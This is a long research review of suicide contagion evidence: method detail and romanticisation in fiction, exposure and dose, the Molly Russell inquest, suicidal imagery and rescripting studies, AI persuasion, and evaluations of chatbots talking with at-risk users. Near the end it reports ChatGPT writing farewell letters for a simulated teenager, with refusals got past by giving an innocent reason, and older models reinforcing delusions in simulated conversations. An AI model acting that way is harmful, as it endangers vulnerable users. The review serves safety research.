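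Researchers could separate the effects of method detail and romanticisation in a trial with four versions of one story, which would either include a method or leave it out, and treat the death either romantically or plainly. To protect participants, they could limit the method to a bare mention. Population studies are unlikely to settle the question. *How does news coverage of suicide affect suicidal behaviour* (Marzano, Spence and colleagues, 2025) still lists the effects of different types of story and wider narratives among subjects for future research.

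The case against method detail is currently stronger than the case against romanticisation. In several countries, deaths by a particular method have repeatedly increased after reports or books publicised it, and there is some evidence from the people involved. The evidence that such publicity raises the total number of suicides is weaker, though a method's lethality gives good reason to expect an increase in some cases. The case against romanticisation rests mostly on theory, a few comparisons with unattractive portrayals, and cases like Seattle that have other explanations.

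### Applying this to fiction

Writers can usually leave method detail out of fiction without weakening the story much. Readers of a story about suicide need to understand the character's state of mind and what the death does to other people, and neither depends on how the character dies. The narrator can stop the evening before and resume with a telephone call the next morning. A detective story may be an exception, because the plot can depend on how someone died. Even then, the writer can say that the detective has worked out the method without giving readers enough detail to copy it. Since so little is lost, even moderate evidence of harm is a good reason for a language model to leave the detail out.

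Romanticisation is harder to remove than method detail because it is a matter of tone, and serious literature about suicide often has some beauty in it. A rule against beauty would exclude much good writing on weak evidence. It might also miss what makes a story dangerous. Goethe gave Werther a slow, ugly death and a burial with no clergyman present, but critics still accused the novel of making suicide attractive, perhaps because readers had spent the whole book immersed in Werther's feelings.

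The same scene could be written in two ways, neither of which includes a method. In both, a young man with debts, who has quarrelled with his father, spends a last evening alone in his flat, and his sister lets herself in the next morning.

In the first version, he becomes calm as soon as he decides. He stops worrying about his debts, the evening light is lovely, and he feels forgiven as he listens to a record he has always liked. His sister finds the room in perfect order and feels that he is finally at rest. At the funeral, their father admits he was wrong.

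The second version keeps the light, the record and even the calm, and its sentences can be just as good. But the narrator lets the reader notice things that the young man overlooks or misreads. He thinks his sister messaged him out of duty, though her message is plainly affectionate, and he has forgotten an appointment with a debt adviser on Thursday. The next morning, his sister has to telephone his employer. The bank still seeks repayment, the father has nothing useful to say, and she never learns what her brother was thinking.

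In the first version, the death ends the young man's pain, settles the quarrel and teaches his father a lesson. In the second, it solves nothing, and the reader can see that other things might have happened. The Toronto result on inevitability slightly supports preferring the second, but it comes from 44 newspaper articles, and nobody appears to have tested a pair of stories like this. The second version might not be safe for everyone either. A reader who is angry with their family could find the sister's grief satisfying, which is one of the objections critics made to *13 Reasons Why*.

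## Does more exposure bring more risk?

How much a person reads or watches may affect risk, as well as content such as method detail and romanticisation. Researchers call this amount the dose, and measure it by the number, length, prominence or intensity of the items. In a dose-response relation, the outcome changes as the dose increases.

When risk rises with exposure, that often counts as evidence of cause. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed this pattern among the things to consider before deciding that one thing causes another. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) quotes his example, the death rate from lung cancer, which rises in a straight line with the number of cigarettes smoked each day. Any other explanation for those deaths would need a factor that is more common among smokers and also increases with the number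 of cigarettes. Hill thought that a factor so closely tied to smoking should be easy to detect.

People who are already suicidal may look for more stories about suicide, and they are also more likely to harm themselves, so the heaviest readers would be at the greatest risk even if the stories had no effect. This is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the exposure and the outcome. Shimonovich and colleagues conclude that a dose-response relation is weaker evidence than many researchers believe, because confounding can easily produce one.

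### Newspaper circulation in Austria

After an Austrian celebrity's suicide in 1990, the country's largest newspaper, which reached almost half the population, covered the death extensively. The newspaper was much more popular in some regions than in others, and Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck (2004) used these differences to measure exposure in *A Dose-Response Relationship Between Imitational Suicides and Newspaper Distribution*. They compared suicides by the reported method in the three weeks before and after the coverage. These deaths rose overall, and rose more where more people read the newspaper. Circulation explained about 40% of the variation between regions.

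An earlier report on the same case, Etzersdorfer's *A Dose-Response Relationship of Imitational Suicides With Newspaper Distribution*, found no association between the newspaper's distribution and changes in suicides during a control period. This makes it less likely that suicides simply fluctuate more in the regions where the newspaper sells well. But the celebrity may have been better known in those regions, and a control period can't rule that out.

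The data also covered only nine regions, so the correlation of 0.62 between circulation and the rise in deaths is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.91. The result reached the usual threshold for significance only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for a positive correlation but not a negative one.

Even if the relation is real, it concerns how many people saw the coverage, not how much each person saw. If a report led to one additional death for every million people who read it, a region where 60% of people read the newspaper would have twice as many additional deaths per resident as a region where 30% do, even though each reader in both regions saw the same report once. The Austrian result is therefore some evidence that exposure matters, but it can't show that reading ten reports is worse than reading one. The same is true of the German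 television serial, where suicides rose more after the broadcast with the larger audience.

Ha and Yang compared seven South Korean celebrities whose deaths had each produced at least 1,200 online news articles with six whose deaths had produced fewer. Suicides rose more after the heavily reported deaths and stayed high for longer. But additional articles reach new readers as well as the same readers again, and the most famous people get the most articles, so fame could account for some of the difference. The relation is also inconsistent, since Fu and Chan found no clear rise after some heavily reported deaths.

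### People who look for more

To study how dose affects a person, researchers have to compare individuals, who largely choose their own dose, and this comparison can be misleading. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 young people, 1,000 are at high risk of harming themselves. In the next month, 20% of the high-risk group and 1% of the others will do so, whatever they see online. Half of the high-risk group look at a lot of self-harm content, compared with 10% of the others. Of the 1,400 heavy viewers, 109 (7.8%) will harm themselves, compared with 2.1% of everyone else. Heavy viewers are therefore nearly four times as likely to harm themselves, even though the content has no effect in this example.

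Researchers can adjust for earlier risk only as well as they have measured it. Krumsvik and colleagues describe a review of nine studies of young people's internet use and suicide attempts. Seven found more attempts among heavy users, but the association shrank considerably once researchers accounted for cyberbullying and poor sleep. Two suggested that moderate users made fewer attempts than people who didn't go online at all.

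Self-selection can also hide or reverse a dose effect, as may have happened with the second season of *13 Reasons Why* (the dispute over suicide rates concerned the first). Arendt, Scherr and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating harmful and helpful effects of watching season 2*, surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 shortly before the season came out in May 2018 and again about a month after. By then, 290 had watched none of it, 214 had watched all of it, and 225 had stopped partway, mostly after about four of the 13 episodes.

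The people who stopped watching partway through the season were worst off, though if each episode did some harm, it should have been those who finished. After adjustment for their earlier answers, those who stopped scored about a quarter of a point higher for suicide risk, on a five-point scale, than the average of the other two groups. The researchers had predicted this, on the theory that people who find a story distressing stop watching it. They had not predicted that students who watched the whole season would report less self-harm and fewer suicidal thoughts than students who watched none, even though students were at higher risk overall.

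Arendt and colleagues suggest that watching the whole season may have helped because it ends fairly hopefully and shows characters getting through a crisis. That is possible, but the benefit is suspiciously large. Their model implies that finishing the season cut students' odds of self-harm by more than three quarters, far more than trials have found for stories meant to help. Students who were doing better may simply have been more able to finish.

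The researchers also matched viewers with similar non-viewers. Students who finished watching still reported less self-harm, but viewers who stopped partway no longer clearly differed from non-viewers in suicide risk. So it isn't clear that the first few episodes harmed anyone. Matching can't correct for differences the questionnaire didn't cover, such as a bad week just before the release.

Viewers who visited the support website advertised after each episode scored 0.35 points higher for suicide risk than other participants. Presumably they went there because they were struggling. People who watch or read a great deal about suicide could be doing so for the same reason, so this kind of data needs to be interpreted with caution. Researchers can reduce the problem by limiting participants' choice of what to watch, as in *Investigating Viewership of Season 3 of “13 Reasons Why”*, a partly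 randomised trial that directed adolescents either to watch the third season or not to watch it.

### Self-harm images on Instagram

Some of the same researchers also studied exposure to self-harm images on Instagram. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*, 43% of 729 young adults had seen such an image there, and 80% of those said they had come across it by accident. People who had seen the images by the first interview were more likely than others to report self-harm at the second, a month later, even after the analysis adjusted for earlier self-harm. Nearly a third of those exposed said they had at some point harmed themselves in the same or a very similar way as a result.

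This is better evidence than a single survey because the exposure came before the later self-harm. It is weaker evidence about dose because the study compared people who had seen such images with people who hadn't. It is also probably not independent of the viewer survey. The number of participants, the dates and the recruitment through gaming sites all match, so these are very likely the same 729 people. More than 80% were women, and all had agreed to take part knowing the study was about suicide in the media.

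### Recommendation feeds

Coming across a post by accident on Instagram is different from coming across a story in a newspaper. Every newspaper reader gets the same pages, while a recommendation feed selects posts for each user, partly based on what that user has viewed before. The feed falls between broadcasting and a language model because its selection is personal but other people write the posts, whereas a language model also writes the text for the user.

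*Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026) uses a 2025 survey of 32,102 pupils aged 11 to 18 in England. About a third of those who answered the question had come across self-harm content online in the past month. Of those who described how they came across it, 66.2% had seen it in their feed or as a suggestion, and 7.5% had searched for it.

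Pupils who searched for self-harm content saw more of it. Among those who had only searched, 30% had seen it just once or twice in the month, compared with 59% of those who had only come across it unintentionally. Searching was also more strongly associated with depression than unintentional exposure was. Bear and colleagues suggest a possible feedback loop, in which a pupil searches for self-harm content, the software recommends more, and the pupil sees it without searching again. If seeing more also makes the pupil feel worse, greater risk leads to more exposure, which raises the risk further. A survey that questions each pupil only once can't separate these two effects.

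The survey also didn't ask what the content was like. In an earlier round, about two thirds of pupils who had looked for self-harm content gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support or meeting others with similar experiences. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content?* (2025) surveyed 3,549 people. Most of those who had seen such content said it worsened their mood, and a minority said they had harmed themselves as a result, but many respondents used social media to look for support. A simple count of posts would treat a recovery story and a graphic image as equal exposure.

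### The Molly Russell inquest

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died in November 2017. In the months before, she had looked at thousands of posts about depression, self-harm and suicide. At the end of the inquest in September 2022, the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she died from self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. According to the campaign group Good Law Project, Walker decided it would not be safe to record her death as suicide.

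Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from the family's solicitors, quotes the coroner's findings. Walker found that the platforms' algorithms had in some circumstances led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of them "selected and provided without Molly requesting them". Some of the content romanticised self-harm, some discouraged talking to people who might have helped, and some portrayed suicide as the inevitable result of a condition from which nobody recovers. Walker thought it likely that this material had harmed Molly's mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

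The companies' representatives gave conflicting evidence about the same kind of material. Meta's head of health and wellbeing told the inquest that most of the Instagram posts were safe, but conceded that two broke the company's rules. Pinterest's head of community operations admitted that its site had not been safe when Molly used it.

An inquest establishes who died, and how, when and where. Under the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009*, its conclusion may not appear to decide civil liability or a named person's criminal liability. The Chief Coroner's guidance also asks coroners to keep their wording brief and neutral. An inquest has no power to hold technology platforms formally responsible for a child's death, although Molly's family said this had happened. In October 2022 Walker recommended separating content for adults from content for children and reviewing the algorithms (ITV News, *Social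 media firms should separate content for adults and children*, 2022). The companies had to reply, but the European Audiovisual Observatory notes that they could propose no action if they explained why.

The phrase "more than minimal" sets a low threshold and doesn't measure how much the content contributed. A single case also can't show how often other young people see similar content without lasting harm. But the inquest established what one person actually saw, which ecological studies can't do. Even that was difficult to establish. Less than a month before the hearings began, Meta handed over more than 1,200 of the Instagram posts Molly had engaged with.

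### What dose could mean for a language model

An AI company that keeps its users' conversations already has the kind of record that Molly's family struggled to obtain. The difficulty is deciding what to count, since dose could be measured in at least five ways. The closest existing evidence on each measure comes from other media or from simulations.

| Possible measure of dose | Closest measurement so far | What remains a guess |
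|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | News articles about a death, and how often pupils saw self-harm content | Whether a tenth story adds anything to the effect of the first nine |
| Length | Episodes watched by people who chose when to stop | Whether a long story affects a reader more than a short one |
| Repetition over weeks | Pupils' own reports of the past month | Whether the effect builds up, or readers get used to the subject |
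| Closeness to the user's life | Whether those affected shared the age or sex of the person portrayed | Whether including the user's own name, friends and troubles raises the risk further |
| Escalation through revisions | Simulated conversations in which risk builds over several turns | Whether the same happens to actual users |

Different measures of exposure can give opposite results. A novelist who drafts 40 chapters about a family after a suicide receives a lot of text but may be in no danger. Another user asks for one page about a lonely man, then asks the model to make him lonelier, give him the user's own job, and remove the friend who telephones. This exposure is tiny when measured by number and length but may be large when measured by closeness and escalation, even though no single request looks alarming.

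Escalation is the hardest of the five to study with older methods, because television viewers can't ask for a bleaker version of a drama. Users can also ask for revisions that make a story less bleak, such as having the friend come back. A useful measure would have to record the direction of the revisions as well as their number.

Self-selection will be a bigger problem in studies of AI-written stories than it was in studies of feeds. Only 7.5% of the exposed pupils in England had searched for self-harm content, whereas nearly every story a language model writes begins with a request. A company might find that users who had asked for 20 stories about suicide were at higher risk than users who had asked for one, but we would expect that difference even if the stories were harmless or slightly helpful.

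Researchers could learn more from changes in exposure that users didn't choose. For example, when a company changes what its model will write, researchers could compare people who made similar requests just before and just after the change. Some users would move to another company's model, which would make the comparison less reliable. The researchers would also still need to find out how people were doing afterwards, which conversation records seldom show.

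A company can treat frequent or increasingly personal requests as a possible sign of distress without waiting for that evidence, because the sign can be useful even if the stories aren't making things worse. Limiting the number of stories is harder to justify, because it protects people only if additional stories do additional harm, and it could deprive users of writing they find helpful.

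## What changes when the text is about the reader and written with them?

When a person asks a language model for a story about their own death, they are the main character and can revise the story as often as they like. Contagion researchers haven't studied this situation, but other psychologists have studied partly similar ones. Some of their results suggest that such a story could be more dangerous than a news report, while others suggest it could be harmless or even helpful.

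### Picturing one's own death

Clinicians usually ask about suicidal thoughts as if they came in words. Holmes, Crane and colleagues (2007), in *Imagery about suicide in depression*, investigated whether these thoughts also come as mental images, which tend to stir stronger emotions than words do. Images can also affect behaviour. In earlier experiments, people who imagined doing something ordinary, such as revising for an exam, became more likely to do it.

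Holmes and colleagues interviewed 15 patients who had been suicidal during past depressions and had since recovered. All 15 recalled having detailed, repetitive images connected with suicide when they were most despairing. For 13 of them, the most significant image was of the future, such as a later attempt or being dead. The researchers called these images flash-forwards, by analogy with the flashbacks people have after trauma. Ten had pictured what might happen if they died, while only four had thought about it in words. The story Claude wrote for Sarah Schwettmann's friend supplied a picture of this kind, including how Schwettmann might react.

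The study shows that such images occur, but not that they lead to suicide attempts. Only four participants had ever made an attempt, and the study had no comparison group. Half of the participants were recalling a period more than five years earlier, with a checklist to prompt them. All had recently finished a course of therapy, and the researchers excluded people with current psychosis, an eating disorder, severe substance misuse or ongoing self-injury.

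Later studies confirm that the images are common, but their effect remains uncertain. Lawrence, Balkind and colleagues (2023), in *Mental imagery of suicide and non-suicidal self-injury*, reviewed 23 articles, estimated that 74% of people in clinical samples had suicidal images, and described the evidence linking the images to suicidal behaviour as preliminary. *Mental images of suicide* found such images in 97% of 33 young people with suicidal ideation, while *Suicidal Mental Imagery in Suicide Attempters* found them in only 38% of 63 people who had attempted suicide in the previous six months. The 38% figure is lower than expected if images are a usual step towards an attempt, although differences in how researchers ask about images could explain some of the gap.

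The images can also be comforting. Ten of the 15 patients found theirs at least moderately comforting, and seven found theirs at least moderately distressing. In *Comfort from suicidal cognition in recurrently depressed patients* (Crane, Barnhofer and colleagues, 2014), a larger study of 217 patients with a history of depression and suicidality, only about 15% took clear comfort from suicidal thoughts. Over the following year, 98 patients relapsed into depression and reported on their suicidal ideation. Those who had taken more comfort at the start had worse ideation during the relapse, even after adjustment for how suicidal they had been before. The effect was modest, explaining an additional 4.5% of the variation. Comfort didn't predict self-harm, but only ten patients harmed themselves, too few for a useful test.

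Crane and colleagues suspect that some people get used to suicidal thoughts until the thoughts bring relief, which could allow the thoughts to escalate. They also cite interviews in which patients said that the thought of suicide helped them to go on living. A user who finds a story about their own death soothing could be in either position, so a company shouldn't treat the comfort as a sign of safety or assume that taking the story away would help.

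Some mental images seem to hold people back from suicide. In interviews with 27 adults from the community who had been depressed, five of the ten with no recorded history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour still described prominent images of death or suicide. For several of those five, the image had a meaning that seemed to make acting less likely. *The Meaning of Mental Imagery in Acute Suicidal Episodes*, based on repeated interviews with people who had been severely suicidal, describes both images that drew people towards suicide and images that helped to prevent it.

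Most of this research concerns images that come to mind unprompted, whereas someone who requests a story is choosing to imagine their death. Maynard, Gregory and colleagues surveyed 197 university students about both kinds of imagery in *The role of suicidal mental imagery and experiential avoidance in suicidality* (2025). Deliberate imagining, which is closer to requesting a story, explained more of the variation in suicidality than intrusive images did. But the survey questioned each student only once, and its measures of imagining and suicidality overlap. The first asked whether students had imagined suicide and the second whether they had thought about it, so a student who often thinks about suicide would score high on both.

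### The motivational-volitional model

Most people who think about suicide never attempt it, so the causes of suicidal thoughts may not be the same as the causes of attempts. The integrated motivational-volitional model separates the two. As O'Connor and Kirtley (2018) explain in *The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour*, it has three phases:

1. In the pre-motivational phase, a person has some vulnerability, such as a hard childhood or a belief that other people expect perfection, and then something goes wrong.
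2. In the motivational phase, the person feels defeated or humiliated, then trapped, and then begins to think of suicide as the way out. Brooding makes it more likely that defeat will turn into feeling trapped. Reasons for living, a sense of belonging and hopes for the future make it less likely that feeling trapped will turn into suicidal thoughts, and feeling like a burden makes it more likely.
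3. In the volitional phase, other factors influence whether the person acts on those thoughts. They are access to means, exposure to other people's suicidal behaviour, fearlessness about death, tolerance of pain, planning, impulsivity, mental imagery, and past attempts or self-harm.

O'Connor and Kirtley list mental imagery because they believe that repeatedly picturing the act works as a rehearsal for it. They also expect media that glamorise suicide to increase the chance that a vulnerable person acts.

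The model gives some idea of which parts of a story might matter. Suppose a man who has just lost his job asks an AI for a story about himself. If every job application in the story fails and nobody will ever employ him, it could strengthen his feeling of being trapped. If he has the AI remove a friend who phones him, the story no longer shows him belonging. A vivid account of the last evening of his life could act as a rehearsal. A more hopeful version could have the opposite effects.

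These are predictions, and the evidence for the model is mostly indirect. Researchers have tested it mainly by comparing people who have attempted suicide with people who have only thought about it. *Transcultural Differences in Risk Factors and in Triggering Reasons* describes one such comparison, by Branley-Bell and colleagues. The two groups were similar on the motivational factors but differed on the volitional ones, as the model predicts. In a study of 4,772 adolescents, psychiatric disorder and exposure to other people's self-harm were the two factors that most clearly separated those who had attempted suicide from those who had thought about it.

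Comparisons of this kind can't easily show which came first, because a person who has survived an attempt may have vivid images as a result of it. The part of the model about glamorising media also isn't separate evidence for contagion, because O'Connor and Kirtley base it on the contagion literature. They acknowledge that researchers can predict suicide no better than they could fifty years ago. So the model is more useful for deciding what to look for in a story than for estimating how much harm the story would do.

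### Asking about suicide

Many people worry that mentioning suicide to someone could put the idea into their head. Researchers have tested this by asking people about suicide and then checking on them afterwards. DeCou and Schumann (2018), in *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, combined the results of 13 articles and found no significant harm. ("Iatrogenic" means caused by the people trying to help.)

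*What's the harm in asking?* pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide with people who weren't, which is a better test because suicidal thoughts rise and fall on their own. Asking had no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. Repeated questions don't seem to do harm either. In research summarised in the National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts*, children who completed more screenings were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts.

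*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) also included studies that exposed people to other suicide-related content. Across 18 studies, suicidal ideation fell slightly (by 0.13 on the standardised scale used for the recovery stories), and it fell nearly twice as much among adolescents as among adults. The adolescent figure comes from comparing people before and after they took part. Someone who joins a study in a bad week will often feel better later whatever the researchers do, so the fall among adolescents isn't good evidence that the content helped.

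This evidence is strong enough to say that a friend, a clinician or a chatbot can ask someone directly whether they are thinking about suicide. It is much weaker for stories, because a question takes a few seconds and leaves the answer open, while a story about the user's death supplies the scene, the mood and the ending. In research, someone is also usually ready to respond if the answer is worrying.

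### Virtual-reality scenes

Some psychologists have gone much further than asking questions, and have put students through realistic first-person scenes in which they could carry out a virtual suicide. Huang, Funsch and colleagues (2021) followed up these students in *Longitudinal studies support the safety and ethics of virtual reality suicide*. If picturing one's own death were dangerous in itself, these scenes should be among the most dangerous things ever tested.

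In one study, 118 students, 62 of whom had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts, went through two scenes and could choose a safe alternative in each. About a month later, 106 returned. None reported having planned or attempted suicide since the first visit, but two of the 56 returning students with a history had seriously considered it. No group skipped the scenes, so the study can't show whether the scenes affected these numbers. But the students' fear of death had not diminished, which counts against the idea that a brief rehearsal makes people less afraid.

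In the other study, researchers randomly assigned 287 students to see suicide scenes or neutral ones. Nearly two years later, 159 of them answered a follow-up survey. Four of the 79 who had seen suicide scenes reported suicidal ideation, as did two of the 80 who had seen neutral ones, and nobody reported a plan or an attempt. The difference could easily be chance. The researchers estimated that the study could reliably detect an effect only if it was at least medium-sized, which here means a rise from 2.5% to about 16%.

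Huang and colleagues conclude that similar or milder material is unlikely to do lasting harm. Their results are reassuring about large effects on students, but a user alone with a chatbot is in a different position. In the study, staff assessed every student's risk, and each visit ended with a scene designed to lift the student's mood. The scenes were unrelated to the students' lives, and the students hadn't asked for them.

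Huang and colleagues describe a related experiment that may be more informative about content. Participants were more likely to choose the virtual suicide when they expected it to spare them stress, but stress alone didn't have this effect. This is some experimental support for the concern about stories in which death solves the character's problems, though a virtual choice is only a stand-in for a real one.

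### Writing about one's own troubles

A person who writes a story with a language model is partly its author, and writing about painful experiences can be good for people. In expressive writing, which the psychologist James Pennebaker introduced in 1986, people write down their deepest thoughts and feelings about a stressful event. *The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* describes an experiment by Lyubomirsky and colleagues in which some students wrote about their worst experience and others only thought about it. Four weeks later, the writers reported better mental health and greater satisfaction with their lives.

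Reviews differ on how well expressive writing works. According to *Effectiveness of online expressive writing in reducing psychological distress*, the largest meta-analysis found that it reduced depression, anxiety and distress, but several others found little or no benefit. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* cites a review that found no lasting effect on depressive symptoms, though more sessions and more specific topics produced larger effects.

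The trial closest to this subject is *Does Writing About Suicidal Thoughts and Feelings Reduce Them?* (Kovac and Range, 2002). In it, 121 undergraduates screened for suicidality wrote for 20 minutes on four days over two weeks. Despite the title, two groups wrote about traumatic events and emotions, one reinterpreting them and the other writing and rewriting about them, while a third group wrote about trivial subjects. Six weeks later, the groups did not differ in suicidality or depression.

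Only 98 students completed the trial, or about 33 in each group. With groups that small, the researchers had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.7 on the standardised scale, three times the benefit that recovery stories had for more vulnerable people. So the trial can't rule out a useful benefit or a moderate harm.

The same researchers, Kovac and Range, had earlier asked students bereaved by suicide to write about either the death or something trivial. *Writing Projects* (2000) reports that those who wrote about the death later felt less of the grief specific to suicide, though their general grief was no different. This modestly supports letting people write about a suicide that has affected them, a more common need than fiction about one's own death.

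It is unclear whether people would still get any of these benefits if a language model did the writing. Smyth and colleagues describe earlier research in which the people who benefited most had used more causal and insight words over the days of writing, as if they were putting together a story. That evidence is correlational, but if the benefit comes from working out one's own account, a user who types one sentence and receives a finished page skips the useful part, which a user who drafts a page and asks for comments still does. Expressive writing also deals mostly with past events, which a person can reinterpret without making them more likely to happen again. A story about a future death may not have that advantage.

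### Rewriting the image with a clinician

In imagery rescripting, a patient calls up a distressing mental image, works out a different sequence of events with a therapist, and rehearses the new version. Schmaal, Paulik and colleagues (2026), in *Rescripting Suicidal Mental Imagery in Young People*, tried this with patients aged 16 to 25 at a specialist clinic in Melbourne. This is the closest that research on imagery and writing comes to revising a story about one's own death.

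The researchers accepted only patients whose image made them more inclined to act, because rewriting an image that was deterring someone could do harm. They excluded anyone who was at acute risk, manic or psychotic. Fifteen patients joined, 12 were eligible for the treatment, and 11 completed it. One patient stopped because the image had a personal value that none of the alternatives could match.

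The therapist tried to find out what the patient needed in the original image, such as relief or being understood, and to meet that need another way in the new version, which didn't have to be happy. Afterwards, suicidal ideation was less severe in nine of the 11 patients and unchanged in the other two. Most also had the images less often and found them less compelling.

The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement was due to the rescripting. The patients were already in treatment, and people often improve after a bad period. Two patients said the sessions had somewhat increased their suicidal feelings, and one of the 11 felt somewhat more likely to act. Two serious events occurred during the study, a suicide attempt and preparations for self-harm, one of them four days after a session. The study team and the treating clinicians judged both unrelated to the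 treatment. That may be right, but a sample of 11 is too small to confirm it.

A therapist in this study checked the patient's risk before each session, postponed the session if the risk was acute, and steered the new version towards safety. A language model that only follows instructions will make a story bleaker or more hopeful, depending on what the user asks for. The study therefore suggests that revising such an image can be safe, and possibly helpful, under skilled guidance, but it provides little evidence about users who revise one without that guidance.

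### Conversation and personalisation

None of this research involved text from a language model. The largest experiments with such text are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after.

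Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message, while others had a conversation with a model. The message moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more with another, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later. But conversations lasted nine minutes on average, far longer than it takes to read 200 words, so some of the advantage may have come from the additional time and text rather than the exchange itself.

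The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. This personalisation added much less, 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no version added more than one point.

Other studies report mixed results on personalisation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that messages matched to a reader's personality were sometimes more persuasive, but that a good generic message often did nearly as well. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters. It also cites Teeny and Matz's argument that matching a message to a trait should help only if the reader considers that trait important.

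Political attitudes are a distant proxy for suicidal thoughts. Agreeing a little more with a policy statement is a much smaller change than coming to see one's own death as a solution, and hardly any participants faced a crisis that depended on their answer. The models were also instructed to persuade participants on a subject the participants hadn't chosen, whereas someone who requests a story has chosen its subject, and the model has no instruction to change their mind.

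The way the models persuaded people doesn't carry over well either. Of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, supplying facts and evidence worked best, and strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. A story about the user's death contains few such claims. If it influences the user, it is more likely to do so by absorbing them in the plot or giving them something to picture.

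The small effect of personalisation is also less reassuring when the text is about the user. A model given a voter's age and party can adjust its argument, but the argument is still about tax or immigration. A story containing the user's name, friends and debts is about the user, and by Teeny and Matz's reasoning, these details should have more effect because people care about them. The reader is also the character in such a story, whereas a television viewer has to identify with someone who at best resembles them. Nobody has measured how much difference that makes, and some people may instead find it jarring to read about themselves.

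### The untested case

The table compares what each kind of research has in common with a story about the user's own death.

| Research | About the person's own death? | Can the person shape the content? | Were people at risk included? | Did a language model write it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews about mental images | Yes | Yes, in imagination | Yes, many after recovery | No |
| Questions about suicide | Yes, as a question | Only by answering | Yes, in some studies | No |
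| Virtual-reality scenes | Yes, in scenes the researchers designed | Slightly | Yes, in one study | No |
| Expressive writing | Rarely | Yes | Yes, in one trial | No |
| Imagery rescripting | Yes | Yes, with a therapist | Yes, but not at acute risk | No |
| Political persuasion | No | Yes, by replying | Not selected for risk | Yes |

None of these studies tested a person at risk who commissions, reads and revises a story about their own death. Researchers can't estimate the effect by combining results, such as adding 41% for the user's ability to reply to the effect of a television drama, because the studies measured different outcomes in different people and the factors may interact. For example, a vivid image might do little harm in a laboratory but more to someone who finds it comforting and is revising the story for the tenth time at night.

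The research leaves out the people who matter most to this question. Schmaal and colleagues excluded patients at acute risk, and Holmes and colleagues waited until patients had recovered. These were sensible precautions, but a chatbot's users include people no clinician has assessed.

Researchers could first study hopeful uses, in which patients and therapists use a language model to draft alternatives to a suicidal image. A trial could compare this with rescripting without a model, and measure how often the image returned, how real and comforting it felt, and whether the patient wanted to act on it. Some patients could write the new version themselves, to test whether it matters who writes it.

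The harmful direction is much harder to study, because no researcher should assign people at risk to read increasingly bleak stories about their own deaths. Even studies that only ask about suicide meet resistance. *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* cites a 2015 survey in which 65% of ethics committee members worried that suicide research might increase participants' risk. The evidence on asking about suicide should ease that worry for interviews and questionnaires, but it doesn't justify an experiment with bleak stories. Researchers will have to learn about those stories mainly from people who have already requested them, which introduces self-selection problems.

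## What have language models written for people at risk?

Chatbot conversations are private, so nobody outside the AI companies can count how often a model has written a poem or a farewell letter for someone close to suicide. Most of the evidence comes from tests that put nobody in danger. The rest comes from a few deaths that became public and from people who gave researchers their chat records.

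In one simple early test, in 2025, researchers posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT for harmful material. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs alcohol and suicide*, it wrote farewell letters to an invented teenager's parents, siblings and friends, though it also frequently gave a crisis hotline. When it refused a request, the researchers easily changed the outcome by giving an innocent reason. This kind of test shows that a model can be led to write a farewell letter, but not how often it would. A few people typing by hand also can't hold comparable conversations with dozens of models.

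### Transluce's evaluation

Simulated users, which are language models playing people, make large comparisons of AI models possible. For an evaluation published on 31 August 2026, Transluce created 157 simulated users, many designed as difficult cases. These simulated users talked to 77 variants of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Automated judges then scored the conversations.

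The simulations produced more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages, or about 650 conversations per variant and 20 messages per conversation. Each simulated user talked with each variant about four times on average. Reusing the same users makes it unlikely that one model scores worse than another only because its users were more troubled.

The judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven are more exploratory, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation.

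To make the simulated users realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real conversations and gave Transluce anonymised patterns from them, but not the conversations themselves, Axios reports. Transluce has published a dataset based on these patterns, along with the simulated conversations, the scores and a template of its agreements with the companies. Other researchers can therefore check most of the work, but they have to trust the companies' account of how real users behave.

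Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they helped users connect with other people much more often than earlier models did. They also reinforced delusions and mania less often. The newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The comparison with older models is imperfect because they are no longer available in consumer apps. Transluce could test them only through the interface for software developers, where safeguards may differ. But Transluce found that, apart from banners listing sources of help, apps were not generally safer than developer interfaces, so the improvement over time is probably real.

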